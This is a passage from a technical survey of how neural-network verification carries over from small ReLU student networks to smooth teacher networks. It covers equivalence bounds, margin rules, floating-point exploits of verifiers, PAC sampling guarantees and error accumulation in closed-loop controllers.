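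In larger teachers, the errors from the individual bands add up. Suppose the teacher has one hidden layer of 300 tanh units with output weights of about 0.1, and each band is 0.01 wide. The solver's answer can then exceed the true gap by up to 300 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.3. Making the bands ten times thinner takes about three times as many pieces. In a deeper teacher, later layers can also enlarge the errors from earlier ones.

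The size of the joint problem is a greater obstacle. If each unit's input ranges over [−2, 2], a band 0.01 wide needs about 13 pieces, or 12 breakpoints, per unit. With one binary variable per breakpoint, a teacher with 300 units adds 3,600 binary variables, while a student with 50 ReLUs adds at most 50, so nearly all the computation goes into handling the teacher. Smaller verification regions help a great deal, because a unit whose input hardly varies may need only one piece.

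### Branch-and-bound on curved units

GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, starts with one pair of lines per curved unit and adds more only where they are needed. It works on any network that can be written as a graph of operations, so the teacher and student can be combined into one network that gives both the same input and subtracts their outputs. GenBaB passes linear bounds backwards from this difference to the input, where the two networks' terms can partly cancel. On [0, 1] in the running example, the student equals x and the teacher is at least 0.762x, so the gap is at most 0.238x.

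For each split, GenBaB chooses which unit to split and where to split it. It takes the splitting point from a table, computed once per network, that lists the point leaving the least area between the lines for each input range. Computing this table took between 49 and 112 seconds for the feed-forward networks in the paper. To choose the unit, GenBaB uses linear bounds saved from the first pass to estimate how much splitting each candidate would improve the final bound.

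GenBaB can prove ε-equivalence for a given ε whenever the true gap is smaller than ε and there is enough time. If the gap is larger, an attack can usually find an input where the teacher and student differ by more than ε. An engineer can bound the gap more tightly by trying different values of ε, but each failed attempt uses the full time limit.

Shi and colleagues tested robustness of single networks, not differences between two, so their results show only roughly what to expect. The table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which the verifier proved robustness within five minutes. The networks are small classifiers of colour photographs, and each pixel value could change by up to 1/255. The method is sound but not exact:

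| Activation | Hidden layers × units | Without splitting | With GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 4 × 500 | 16 | 24 |
| tanh | 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 |
| tanh | 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 |
| GELU | 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU | 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 |

The images are hard cases, because Shi and colleagues had removed those that a simpler method could verify and those for which an attack succeeded, but the success rate still falls quickly with size. For a joint problem, the verifier would also have to handle the student's ReLUs and prove that the difference between the networks' outputs stays within a narrow range, which is often harder than proving that one class stays ahead of the others.

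### Going through a ReLU network of the teacher's size

The intermediate network R from the test that separates the two sources of imitation error can also help here. If R differs from T by at most ε₁ and from S by at most ε₂, then T and S differ by at most ε₁ + ε₂. When R is initialized with the teacher's weights, its layers correspond to those of T, so differential verification is well suited to comparing the two. Exact methods can compare R with S.

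Differential tools have so far mostly assumed that both networks use the same activation, but *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to compare a network with a copy in which a polynomial replaces the activation function. The extension uses bounds on the activation's slope and on the largest gap between the activation and the polynomial.

Similar reasoning works for GELU and ReLU. GELU's slope never exceeds 1.13, and GELU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.17. If the inputs to two matching units differ by at most δ, their outputs therefore differ by at most 1.13δ + 0.17. If the two networks have identical weights, δ is zero in the first layer, so each pair of outputs differs by at most 0.17. But for a unit in the next layer with 100 incoming weights of ±0.1, δ could be as large as 100 × 0.1 × 0.17 = 1.7. The bound is too loose to be useful after a layer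 or two. It is much tighter over small regions where most units' inputs are far from zero, since GELU and ReLU differ by only 0.004 at an input of 3 or −3.

Hardening the teacher first would also help. Pérez-Corral and colleagues' λ-GELU ends training within about 0.001 of ReLU, which would cut the 1.7 to 0.01. The bound would then apply to the hardened network, so the engineer would have to deploy it instead of the original teacher.

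### Does the bound make the student unnecessary?

All of these methods analyse the teacher's smooth activations over the whole region. One objection is that an engineer who can do that could verify the teacher directly and skip the student.

The running example supports the objection. Suppose the property is that the teacher's output never exceeds 1.1 on [0, 2]. Since tanh is increasing, its largest value there is tanh(2) = 0.964, and one step of interval arithmetic proves the property. Going through the student takes more work and doesn't prove it, because adding the student's maximum of 1 to the difference bound of 0.238 gives 1.238, which is above 1.1. For a single property, verifying the teacher directly should be the first thing to try.

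Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest an answer for cases where someone has many properties to verify on a large network. They propose proving equivalence once and then verifying all the properties on the smaller network. Let B be the time needed to bound the gap, t the time to verify one property on the teacher, and s the time to verify one on the student. Going through the student saves time if

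B + ns < nt, or n > B / (t − s),

where n is the number of properties. If the bound takes ten hours, a property takes ten minutes on the teacher and one minute on the student, the method pays off from the 67th property onwards. These figures are only an illustration. Kleine Büning and colleagues did not test the idea, and they wrote that it would need more scalable methods. None of the experiments described here measures such a saving for a smooth teacher.

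The calculation also assumes that the same bound applies to every property, so all the properties must concern inputs inside the region where the engineer proved it. That is plausible for a controller with a fixed operating range. It is much less plausible for image classifiers, where each robustness property covers a small box around a different image. A bound proved for one box need not hold for another, so B recurs with every image.

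The bound must also be small enough to be useful, because each property has to hold for the student with a margin that covers the bound. A single ε for the whole region can be larger than necessary in some parts. In the running example, the gap is 0.238 at x = 1 but never exceeds 0.038 on [0, 0.5] or 0.095 on [1.5, 2]. The verifier already computes bounds for separate parts of the region, so an engineer can keep them and use the smaller values where they apply.

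However, someone who stores results for each part of the region could also store bounds on the teacher itself. Twenty equal cells on [0, 2] enclose tanh in ranges at most 0.1 wide, whereas the student with ε = 0.238 gives a band 0.476 wide. This table of ranges is simpler and more precise for one input, but with five inputs and the same spacing it has 3.2 million entries. The student may still have only a few dozen ReLUs, and an exact verifier can process it as a single network. Its advantage is therefore its compact description of the teacher, which later proofs can reuse.

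The bound is valid only as long as neither network changes. If the engineer retrains the teacher, or prunes the student to make it easier to verify, they have to compute a new bound.

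## What a property proved on the student says about the teacher

A proof about the student applies directly only if the student is the network in use. If the teacher stays in use, the engineer needs either a proven bound on the gap between the two networks or an argument from samples, and these support very different conclusions.

### When the student is deployed

The proof covers exactly the inputs in the verification region. If the region is a box of controller states, the software can check at each step whether the current state is in the box and switch to a fallback controller if it is not. Image classifiers are harder to protect this way because each robustness proof covers a small box around one known image, and a new photograph usually lies in none of these boxes. The property may also be too weak. Shriver and colleagues' 11-neuron student satisfied all ten steering properties even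 though it imitated its teacher poorly.

A less obvious problem is that the deployed software rounds its results, whereas an exact verifier assumes real-number arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit the difference. They trained ReLU classifiers of digits and small colour photographs with RS loss, and used MIPVerify as the exact verifier. Their attack has three steps:

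1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just calls the network robust around it. At a brightness lower by one part in ten million, the verifier no longer does.
2. Use the verifier to find the image in the surrounding box where the correct class has almost the smallest lead.
3. Change patches of that image at random by up to 0.0000002 per pixel, and keep the changes that reduce the lead in the real software, until the predicted class flips.

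They tried this on 64 images with each of five standard ways of computing a convolution, for 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found an image inside a box that MIPVerify had declared safe that the software misclassified. The fastest convolution method, which also rounds least accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82, and the others for between 8 and 18 each. A network with the same weights and proof can therefore be safe on one machine and unsafe on another.

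The attack depends on finding an input with almost no margin. The largest margin that the random changes overcame was 0.00032, so a student with a margin of 0.1 is unlikely to fail in this way by accident. Jia and Rinard nevertheless reject the obvious remedy of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. The verifier's rounding error has no proven limit, so nobody can know whether the allowance is large enough. An attacker who designs the network can also make tiny errors change the result. Jia and Rinard fooled CROWN, which is sound in theory, with a network in which one class has a fixed score of 0.0000001 and the other's score should always be zero. They note that an attacker could then multiply the scores by ten million to make them look ordinary.

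That example exploited the way verifiers often simplify a network by merging stably active units into the next layer. An engineer might simplify a student the same way. Merging produces new weights, which round differently from the old ones, so an engineer who verifies a merged student should deploy the merged version.

### Checking the proof in exact arithmetic

The verifier and the deployed software both make rounding errors, and each needs a separate remedy. For the verifier, *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes that each step of the search output a certificate that a simple program can check with exact fractions. The search can still use ordinary rounded arithmetic, because a wrong certificate fails the check.

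The certificates use Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. The constraints of a subproblem can be written as Av ≤ b, where v contains all the variables. If the inequalities can be multiplied by non-negative numbers so that the left-hand sides add up to zero and the right-hand sides add up to a negative number, the subproblem has no solution.

The running example needs only two multipliers. On [0, 2] the student's output is x − y₂, and the encoding of the second ReLU includes y₂ ≥ x − 1. To prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, the verifier assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction:

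- x − y₂ ≤ 1 (from the ReLU)
- −x + y₂ ≤ −1.5 (the assumption that the output is at least 1.5)

Adding the two lines with multipliers of 1 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.5, so the checker only has to add a few fractions. If the search splits the problem, it produces one certificate per subproblem, and the checker must also confirm that the subproblems together cover the region. The checker also needs similar certificates for the bounds l and u, since the encoding is exact only if they are valid. Gokavarapu proves that a contradiction among constraints on k variables never needs more than k + 1 nonzero multipliers, which keeps each certificate short.

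Such a certificate holds for the student in exact arithmetic, but the deployed student rounds. The engineer can bound the rounding error for ordinary sums of products. Adding n products in single precision changes the result by at most about n × 0.00000006 times the sum of their absolute values. For a unit with 50 inputs whose products total 10 in absolute value, the error is at most about 0.00003. Interval arithmetic can then carry these errors through the remaining layers to give a bound η on the change in the output, which is practical for a student with a few dozen units. This bound does not cover convolution methods that rearrange the sums, so Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results apply to.

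They also suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, coarse enough that the software can round away every numerical error. All implementations then give identical answers, but the rounding becomes part of the network, so the verifier has to encode it too.

### When the teacher is deployed and ε is known

Now suppose the teacher stays in use, and the engineer has proved by one of the joint methods that no output differs between the two networks by more than ε anywhere in the region. Let the property be a linear inequality on the outputs, c·T(x) ≤ d, where c is a list of coefficients. Suppose an exact verifier shows that the student satisfies it with a margin m, so that c·S(x) ≤ d − m throughout the region. Then

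c·T(x) = c·S(x) + c·(T(x) − S(x)) ≤ d − m + ‖c‖₁ε,

where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The inequality holds because each output contributes at most its coefficient's absolute value times ε. The teacher therefore satisfies the property whenever

m ≥ ‖c‖₁ε.

An engineer who knows only ε cannot justify a margin smaller than ‖c‖₁ε. Shifting each of the student's outputs by ε in the most harmful direction gives a possible teacher T that is ε-equivalent to the student, and its worst value of c·T(x) exceeds the student's worst value by exactly ‖c‖₁ε. If ε is a bound for the ideal teacher, the actual teacher's rounding error must be added to it.

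For a classifier, the property is that class y scores higher than another class j, or T_j(x) − T_y(x) < 0. The coefficients are 1 and −1, so ‖c‖₁ = 2 and the student's lead must exceed 2ε. If ε is 0.5, a student lead that is always at least 1.2 proves that the teacher chooses the same class, but a lead of 0.9 is too small to prove it.

Some properties allow several acceptable outcomes. For example, "the network never recommends a left turn" means that at every input some other recommendation scores higher than a left turn. The rule still works if, at every input, some other recommendation beats a left turn by more than 2ε in the student, and that recommendation can differ between inputs.

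In the running example, ε is 0.238 and there is a single output, so the required margin is 0.238:

| Property | Student's margin | Transfers by the rule? | True of the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at least 0.9 on [1, 2] | 0.1 | No | No, the output is 0.762 at x = 1 |
| Output at least 0.7 on [1, 2] | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Output at most 0.7 on [0, 0.6] | 0.1 | No | Yes, the output never exceeds 0.537 |

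The student satisfies all three properties. The teacher violates the one in the first row, so relying on the student's proof alone would have led to a false conclusion about the teacher. Both networks satisfy the property in the last row, but the student's margin there is the same as in the first row, so the rule can't distinguish the two cases.

### Getting more out of the bound

Better information about the gap can show that the last property holds for the teacher after all. On [0, 0.6], the two networks never differ by more than 0.063, so the student's margin of 0.1 is sufficient. The sign of the gap also helps. The teacher's output is never above the student's on [0, 2], so any upper limit on the student's output there also holds for the teacher, with no margin needed. A verifier that bounds T − S and S − T separately provides this information with little extra computation, and the engineer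 should keep both bounds instead of only the larger one.

For classifiers, bounding the difference between the two networks' leads is often better than bounding the difference between their scores. Suppose every score in the student is 3 higher than in the teacher, a shift that distillation on softmax outputs can produce. Then ε is 3 and the rule requires a lead of 6, although the two networks always choose the same class with the same lead. If the engineer proves directly that the lead of y over j differs by at most γ between the networks, the student needs a lead of only γ, which is never more than 2ε. If the two networks are top-1 equivalent throughout the region, any property that concerns only the chosen class transfers without a margin.

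A teacher and student can agree on the class but differ in confidence. In *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) study whether the two disagree near correctly classified examples, and how the student's confidence compares with the teacher's. They call the second question relative calibration, and argue that earlier work on robust distillation had overlooked it.

The same reasoning can also show that a property fails. Let v be the largest value of c·S(x) in the region, which an exact verifier can compute. The teacher's largest value then lies between v − ‖c‖₁ε and v + ‖c‖₁ε. The property holds for the teacher if this whole range is at or below d, and fails if the whole range is above d. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. In the running example, the student's maximum on [0, 2] is 1, so the teacher's lies between 0.762 and 1.238, and its true value is 0.964.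 An exact verifier for the student, combined with ε, is therefore an incomplete verifier for the teacher.

### Why a small test error is not enough

Often the engineer has no proven ε and only knows that the two networks agree closely on test inputs. Suppose they disagree on a share p of all inputs. The chance of finding no disagreement in n random inputs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 99% confidence that p is below 0.1%, the engineer needs 4,603 inputs without a single disagreement. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 4.6 million inputs. A statement about every input would require a limit of zero, which no finite sample can give.

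A small share of inputs can still include the one that matters. In the running example, two extra tanh units with large weights could add a spike of width 0.000001 to the teacher's output somewhere in [0, 2]. A million random inputs would miss the spike 61% of the time. An attacker who can compute gradients does not choose inputs at random, so the small probability that a random input hits the spike gives little protection.

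With a limit on how fast the gap can change, the samples would also bound the gap at the inputs between them. In the running example, the gap changes at a rate of at most 0.58 on [0, 2]. Every input lies within 0.05 of one of the 21 points 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 2, and the largest gap at those points is 0.238, so the gap is never more than 0.238 + 0.05 × 0.58 = 0.267. But the limit on the rate comes from analysing the teacher, so this is another way of proving ε and doesn't remove the need to prove it.

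### The PAC argument

Sampling can still support a weaker, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) conclusion: with high probability over the draw of the sample, exceptions are rare. *Distillation based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees* (Indri, Blohm and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to carry global robustness from student to teacher. Global robustness means that small changes to an input do not alter the predicted class anywhere in the input space. Every classifier with more than one class has inputs near a boundary, where a small change does alter the class, so the usual definition covers only inputs where the network's confidence is above a threshold.

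The student must be small enough to verify for global robustness, and distillation must align its gradients with the teacher's, as Shao and colleagues do. Under these conditions, Indri and colleagues derive how many samples distillation needs for the student's proof to give a PAC guarantee on the teacher. They intend the method for any network, which would include teachers with smooth activations.

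Their argument infers the teacher's robustness from the student's, the reverse of Shao and colleagues' proposition. This inference is the useful one for verification, but gradient alignment alone does not guarantee it. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, one student resisted attacks better than its GELU teacher, so a student can be robust even when its teacher is not.

The first condition is also hard to meet. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* describes a way to verify confidence-based global robustness by joining two copies of the network, approximating the softmax soundly, and passing the result to Marabou. Few useful students are small enough for methods of this kind, which are limited to networks with hundreds of parameters, according to Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*.

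The sample size comes from a construction called an ε-net. To keep ε for the gap between the networks, write p for the probability involved here. A sample is a net for a family of sets if it contains at least one point from every set in the family that has probability p or more. Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, explains that the 2024 method used balls in the input space as the family, and gives a sufficient sample size for nets in general. Apart from a negligible term, a random sample of size s is a net with probability at least 1 − δ if

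s ≥ (2 / (p ln 2)) · (ln(1/δ) + D ln(2s)).

D is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the family of sets is. For ordinary round balls, D is one more than the number of inputs. With p and δ both at 1%, images of 784 pixels need about 3.6 million samples.

If the two networks choose the same class at every point of such a net, then every ball with probability p or more contains a point where they agree, because it contains a point of the net. This holds for all balls at once, so the engineer may train the student on the same sample. But disagreements can form thin layers or scattered pockets that contain no ball of that probability, and agreement on the net does not rule those out. Blohm's related criticism of the 2024 approach is that a ball containing no sample point usually has no meaning of its own, so the guarantee may establish nothing about any particular input.

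### Sampling the teacher without a student

Blohm and colleagues dropped the student. They draw random inputs and, for each one, compute the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different class. A counterexample is an input with confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ. Two thresholds define this family of sets, so D is 2 however many inputs the network has. With p and δ at 1%, the formula now gives a sample size of about 6,800 instead of 3.6 million.

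If the sample contains no counterexample, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of confident inputs that are closer than ρ to a change of class is below p/r. Here r is a lower limit, estimated from the same sample, on the share of all inputs that are confident. One sample covers all values of ρ and κ together. They used two settings, both with δ at 1%:

| How they measured the distance | p | r | Samples | Limit on exceptions |
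|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 989,534 | 1% |
| auto_LiRPA (sound, not exact) | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 31,635 | 5% |

The attack in the first row can miss the nearest counterexample, so that row's guarantee covers only the counterexamples the attack finds. The second row's guarantee concerns true robustness, because auto_LiRPA gives a distance within which the class provably cannot change.

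The tests used standard image classifiers with 39,000 to 9.5 million parameters. The argument treats the network as a black box, so it applies unchanged to a tanh or GELU network as long as the tool that measures the distance can handle one. In 211 of 230 runs, separate test images were consistent with the guarantee. Blohm and colleagues suggest that many of the 19 exceptions arose because they simulated fresh data by adding noise to validation images, so the sample differed slightly in distribution from the test images.

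The guarantee is very sensitive to such differences. If the two distributions assign probabilities that differ by up to Λ, the limit on exceptions rises from p/r to (p + Λ)/(r − Λ). For the first row of the table, a Λ of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to about 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 raises it above 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

When only samples are available, the student adds little to the guarantee. Sampling the teacher directly gives the same kind of conclusion with far fewer samples and does not require faithful distillation. Neither method guarantees that a property holds for every input, and neither do conformal bounds, which use the errors in sample runs of a controller to bound the error in a new run with a chosen probability.

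### A study that limits its own claim

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) is unusually explicit about what its proof does not cover. The teachers are neural policies that steer a team of drones on a grid and exchange messages. The students are decision trees, not ReLU networks, so the verification does not involve the teacher's activation function. The verifier, PRISM, computes the probability of an event in a finite model. It covers the whole model, but the model only approximates the drones' behaviour.

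For five drones, the trees chose the same action as the teachers in 97.9% of held-out cases. PRISM calculated a 0.3% probability of a collision during a run, below the permitted 1%. To transfer this result to the teachers, Farooq and Iqbal add the chance that a tree and its teacher disagree at some point in the run. Over 200 steps with 2.1% disagreement, this adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so they call the bound "vacuous". To keep the total under 1%, the disagreement rate would have to be at most 0.0035%, or about one decision in 29,000.

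Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the teachers in 10,000 runs. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them, and for the three safety properties they compared, the simulation results were within 0.6 percentage points of PRISM's. The rate at which the drones reached all their targets differed more, at 48.2% in simulation and 43.8% in PRISM. They write that they "do not claim provably conservative bounds", and list three sources of error: the distillation, the way the model treats uncertain decisions in the tree, and the behaviour of neighbouring drones, which they estimated from sample runs. The results also assume that the drones start at random positions, so a clustered start could be more dangerous.

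This is a fair account of the evidence, and it shows that the safety claim for the teachers depends little on the trees, because the simulation estimates the teachers' collision rate directly. The trees also let an engineer read the decisions that lead to a collision and use PRISM to look for situations worth simulating.

### Counterexamples transfer more easily than proofs

A proof about the student covers infinitely many inputs, and the teacher might differ from the student on any of them. A counterexample is a single input, so the engineer can check whether the teacher fails too by running it once on that input. This check does not need ε. If the teacher fails when run in the deployed software, rounding is not a concern either, because the failure occurred in the software itself.

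Baninajjar and colleagues' comparison of a ReLU network with its sparse copy illustrates the difference, although it involved no distillation. More than a fifth of the properties that Marabou proved for the copy were false for the original, whereas every property it refuted for the copy was also false for the original. The result for refutations is weaker evidence than it seems, because Marabou had shown very few properties to be true of the original.

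A teacher that satisfies the property at the student's counterexample may still violate it at another input. Suppose the property is that the output is at most 0.95 on [0, 2]. The verifier may return x = 1, where the student's output is 1. The teacher's output there is only 0.762, but it exceeds 0.95 at every input above 1.83. A gradient search on the teacher starting from x = 1 would find this violation quickly, so it is worth running one before dismissing a counterexample.

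If that search finds nothing, the engineer can add the point to the student's training data, retrain and verify again. The final student may satisfy the property while the teacher still violates it somewhere else. To rule that out, the engineer has to prove ε for that student and check that its margin is large enough.

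## Controllers: how imitation error accumulates in a closed loop

A controller's output affects its next input, so a teacher and a student that start in the same state soon respond to different inputs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a controller can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, because small errors compound.

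Properties of controlled systems therefore usually concern the reachable set, the set of all states the system can be in at a given time from a given set of initial states. If the teacher stays in use, the engineer has to know how far the system it controls can drift from the one the student controls. A bound ε on the difference between the networks at the same input does not directly give that distance.

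### The error recursion

Suppose the system moves from state x to state f(x, u) when the controller chooses action u. Run the teacher and the student in two copies of the system from the same start, and let e(t) be the distance between the two states after t steps. The recursion needs three constants:

- L_x limits how much a difference in state grows in one step if the action is the same.
- L_u limits how much a difference in action changes the next state.
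- L_S is the student's Lipschitz constant.

Let x be the state in the teacher's copy and x′ the state in the student's. The two actions differ by

‖T(x) − S(x′)‖ ≤ ‖T(x) − S(x)‖ + ‖S(x) − S(x′)‖ ≤ ε + L_S·e(t).

The first term is the imitation error at one state, and the second is the student's response to being in a different state. After one step of the dynamics,

e(t+1) ≤ L_x·e(t) + L_u·(ε + L_S·e(t)) = L·e(t) + L_u·ε, with L = L_x + L_u·L_S.

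Applying this repeatedly from e(0) = 0 gives a geometric series:

e(t) ≤ L_u·ε·(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) = L_u·ε·(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1) for L ≠ 1.

Each step adds a new error of at most L_u·ε and multiplies the old ones by L. With L_u = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the result depends almost entirely on L:

| L | Bound after 20 steps | Bound after 60 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.050 | Never exceeds 0.05 |
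| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 0.29 | 15 | Grows exponentially |

A safety property carries over to the teacher if the student's reachable set stays farther than e(t) from every unsafe state. This is the margin rule applied to states instead of outputs. With L = 1.1, such a margin may be realistic for 20 steps but hardly for 60. Keeping the bound below 0.1 for 60 steps would require an ε of about 0.00033, roughly 150 times smaller. Since the error of a piecewise-linear approximation shrinks with the square of the number of pieces, a student with one input would need about 12 times as many pieces.

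The recursion uses the bound ε at the teacher's state, which the engineer does not know. That state lies within e(t) of the student's reachable set, so the engineer only needs to check, at each step, that this set enlarged by e(t) stays inside the region where the bound holds.

### When feedback keeps the error small

If L is below 1, the error never exceeds L_u·ε/(1 − L), however long the system runs. Few useful controllers meet this condition, because L adds the student's sensitivity to that of the dynamics. This is equivalent to assuming that every action pushes the two copies of the system further apart, even though a good controller's actions bring them closer together.

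A better constant treats the dynamics and the student as one function, x ↦ f(x, S(x)). If this function never increases distances by more than a factor K, the same argument gives

e(t+1) ≤ K·e(t) + L_u·ε.

For example, the one-state system x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.1u(t) drifts away from zero without control. The teacher's action is −3 tanh(x) and the student's is −3S(x), where S is the three-piece student from the running example. The general recursion has L = 1.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4, so its bound grows without limit. For states between −1 and 1, however, S(x) = x, so the student's loop maps x to 1.1x − 0.3x = 0.8x and K = 0.8. Both loops stay in that interval once they are in it. The two actions differ by at most 3 × 0.238 = 0.714, so the two states are never more than 0.0714/0.2 = 0.36 apart.

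Outside that interval, the student's action is constant and no longer corrects differences, so K rises to 1.1. Starting from x = 2.99, the student brings the state down to 0.38 after 60 steps. The teacher's action is only 0.015 weaker at the start, but that makes it slightly too weak to overcome the drift, and its state reaches about 4.4 after 60 steps and keeps growing. An exact verifier could correctly prove that the student brings every state in [0, 2.99] below 0.5 within 60 steps, but the property would be false for the teacher.

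In a system with several state variables, a stable loop can temporarily increase the distance between two states before reducing it, so K may exceed 1 even though every error eventually dies out. Measuring distance in a way that suits the system solves this problem, and an example with model predictive control appears below.

The studies in the rest of this section show how to handle the closed loop, but none of them starts from a network with smooth activations. An engineer with a tanh teacher would still have to obtain ε by one of the joint methods for smooth networks.

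### Enlarging the student's actions at every step

Instead of summarising the system in a few constants, an engineer can carry sets of states forward. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, do this by computing a bound ρ on the distance between the outputs of a controller and a smaller version of it. In the terms used here, ρ is ε for the region concerned. They obtain it by joining the two networks on one input and bounding the norm of the difference. The method then repeats four steps for each sampling interval:

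1. Start with a set that contains every state the system can be in.
2. Compute a set that contains all the student's actions for those states.
3. Enlarge that set by the bound on the difference, so that it also contains the teacher's actions.
4. Compute every state that the system can reach with any of those actions.

If the first set contains all of the teacher's possible states, then so does the last one, and the same argument applies at the next step. The argument requires no Lipschitz constant and allows nonlinear dynamics.

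The example is a car that has to keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes. The teacher is a ReLU network with five layers of 20 units, and the student has two layers of five units. The verification uses IGNNV for the networks and CORA for the car's motion. Both tools over-approximate, so the verification is not exact. Computing the reachable set for three seconds of driving (300 control steps) took 12.4 seconds with the teacher and 1.1 seconds with the student. These times exclude computing ρ, which the engineer has to do only once.

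However, the published algorithm mistakenly enlarges the student's actions by only ρ/2, although Xiang and Shao define ρ as the largest distance between the two networks' outputs. In the running example, the student always outputs 1 on [1, 2], and the largest gap is 0.238. Enlarging the output by half of that in each direction gives the range from 0.881 to 1.119, which misses the teacher's output of 0.762 at x = 1. The algorithm is sound only with the full ρ. It also needs to check that the controller's inputs stay in the region for which ρ was computed, which the published version does not do.

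The correction may not matter much in the car example. Here ρ is 1.02, about half the size of the braking command given to the car ahead. Ignoring drag and feedback, an extra 0.51 in the acceleration command for three seconds moves the car by about 1.7 metres. The cars start at least 83 metres apart, and the required distance is initially about 52 metres. In the paper's plots, the enlarged reachable set also encloses the one computed directly from the teacher, but one example does not replace the missing proof.

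Enlarging the actions makes the analysis looser, because it allows the imitation error to take its worst value, in the worst direction, at each of the 300 steps, whereas a real teacher and student differ in a consistent way. The reachability tools add their own looseness, and Marzari and colleagues note that this kind of conservatism grows with the length of the run.

### Comparing two controllers at different states

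Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, return to the recursion but obtain its constants from a verifier. They ask whether two controllers K₁ and K₂ satisfy

‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ M·‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε

for all pairs of states x₁ and x₂ in a region. Setting x₁ = x₂ gives ordinary ε-equivalence. The extra term covers the later steps, when the two controllers are no longer in the same state. Any student with Lipschitz constant L_S that is ε-equivalent to its teacher meets the condition with M = L_S, but a verifier may be able to prove it with smaller constants.

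The check uses one ReLU network that contains both controllers and takes both states as inputs. Since |a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), a few extra ReLUs can compute the distance between the two inputs and the distance between the two outputs. The verifier nnenum, which can be exact for ReLU networks, then searches for a pair of states that violates the inequality. The combined network has twice as many inputs as a single controller, which matters little for a controller with two states but a lot for one with ten.

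For a linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), the recursion becomes

e(t) ≤ ‖B‖·ε·(1 − hᵗ)/(1 − h), with h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖·M.

Habeeb and colleagues tested this on a simulated rocket landing, where the controller sets the thrust from the rocket's height and velocity. They trained five ReLU controllers separately by reinforcement learning, so none of them is a student of another. They also used a second version of the dynamics, in which height and velocity shrink by a fifth at each step. That is not realistic for a rocket, but it makes h smaller than 1. With M = 1 and ε = 2, the bounds are:

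| Dynamics | h | Bound after 10 steps | Same formula after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 1.101 | 3.20 | About 30,000 |
| Shrinking version | 0.901 | 1.31 | 2.02 |

The starting height is 60 and the starting velocity 40, so the first bound is useless after 100 steps. In simulation the two systems always stayed closer together than the bound, which overestimated the distance by much more when h was above 1. Habeeb and colleagues say their method mainly needs tighter bounds before it can carry safety proofs from one controller to another.

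For the rocket, no choice of M helps, because ‖A‖ alone is 1.001. When several pairs of M and ε can be proved, they found that the smallest M gives the tightest bound, even though its ε is larger. This fits the formula, in which ε only multiplies the result, while M is part of a term raised to a power.

Refuting conformance usually took seconds, because one pair of states is enough to disprove it. Proving it took longer, and the time depended strongly on network size. For pairs of aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with three inputs and 100 hidden units each, every check finished within a second.

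### A small network that imitates model predictive control

The recursion fails for many stable systems. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* shows how to avoid this problem for model predictive controllers, which plan several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, apply the first action, and then plan again from the new state. Solving such a problem at every step can be too slow for a small on-board computer, so engineers train networks to imitate the controller.

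*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (Li and You, 2026) studies how large a ReLU network must be for the closed loop to remain safe and stable. The main example is a mass that a limited force must bring to rest at the origin. The state is the mass's position and velocity, and the action must lie between −1 and 1. The teacher is the optimisation itself, not a network. For linear systems with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, the optimal action is a piecewise-linear function of the state, with 115 pieces in this example.

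Their theorem gives a network size that is always sufficient. For this example, one such network is about 666,000 units wide and 2,223 layers deep, with roughly 10¹⁵ parameters. The network they trained has three hidden layers of eight ReLUs and 177 parameters, and it meets the accuracy requirement by a wide margin.

The theorem greatly overestimates the required size because it has to cover the hardest function with the teacher's Lipschitz constant, and the real teacher is much simpler. On 72% of the region, the teacher applies the full force in one direction. Li and You describe the theorem's size as conservative, and it is little help to an engineer in sizing a student. The theorem does prove that some finite size always works, and the size it gives does not depend explicitly on the number of pieces in the teacher, which can grow exponentially with the planning horizon.

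The guarantee for the small network comes from checking it after training. Since the teacher often uses the full force, even a tiny imitation error could push the student's action past the limit. Li and You therefore trained it on a slightly weaker copy of the teacher, whose action never exceeds 0.99911. They minimised a smooth maximum of the errors instead of their average. The check then has two parts:

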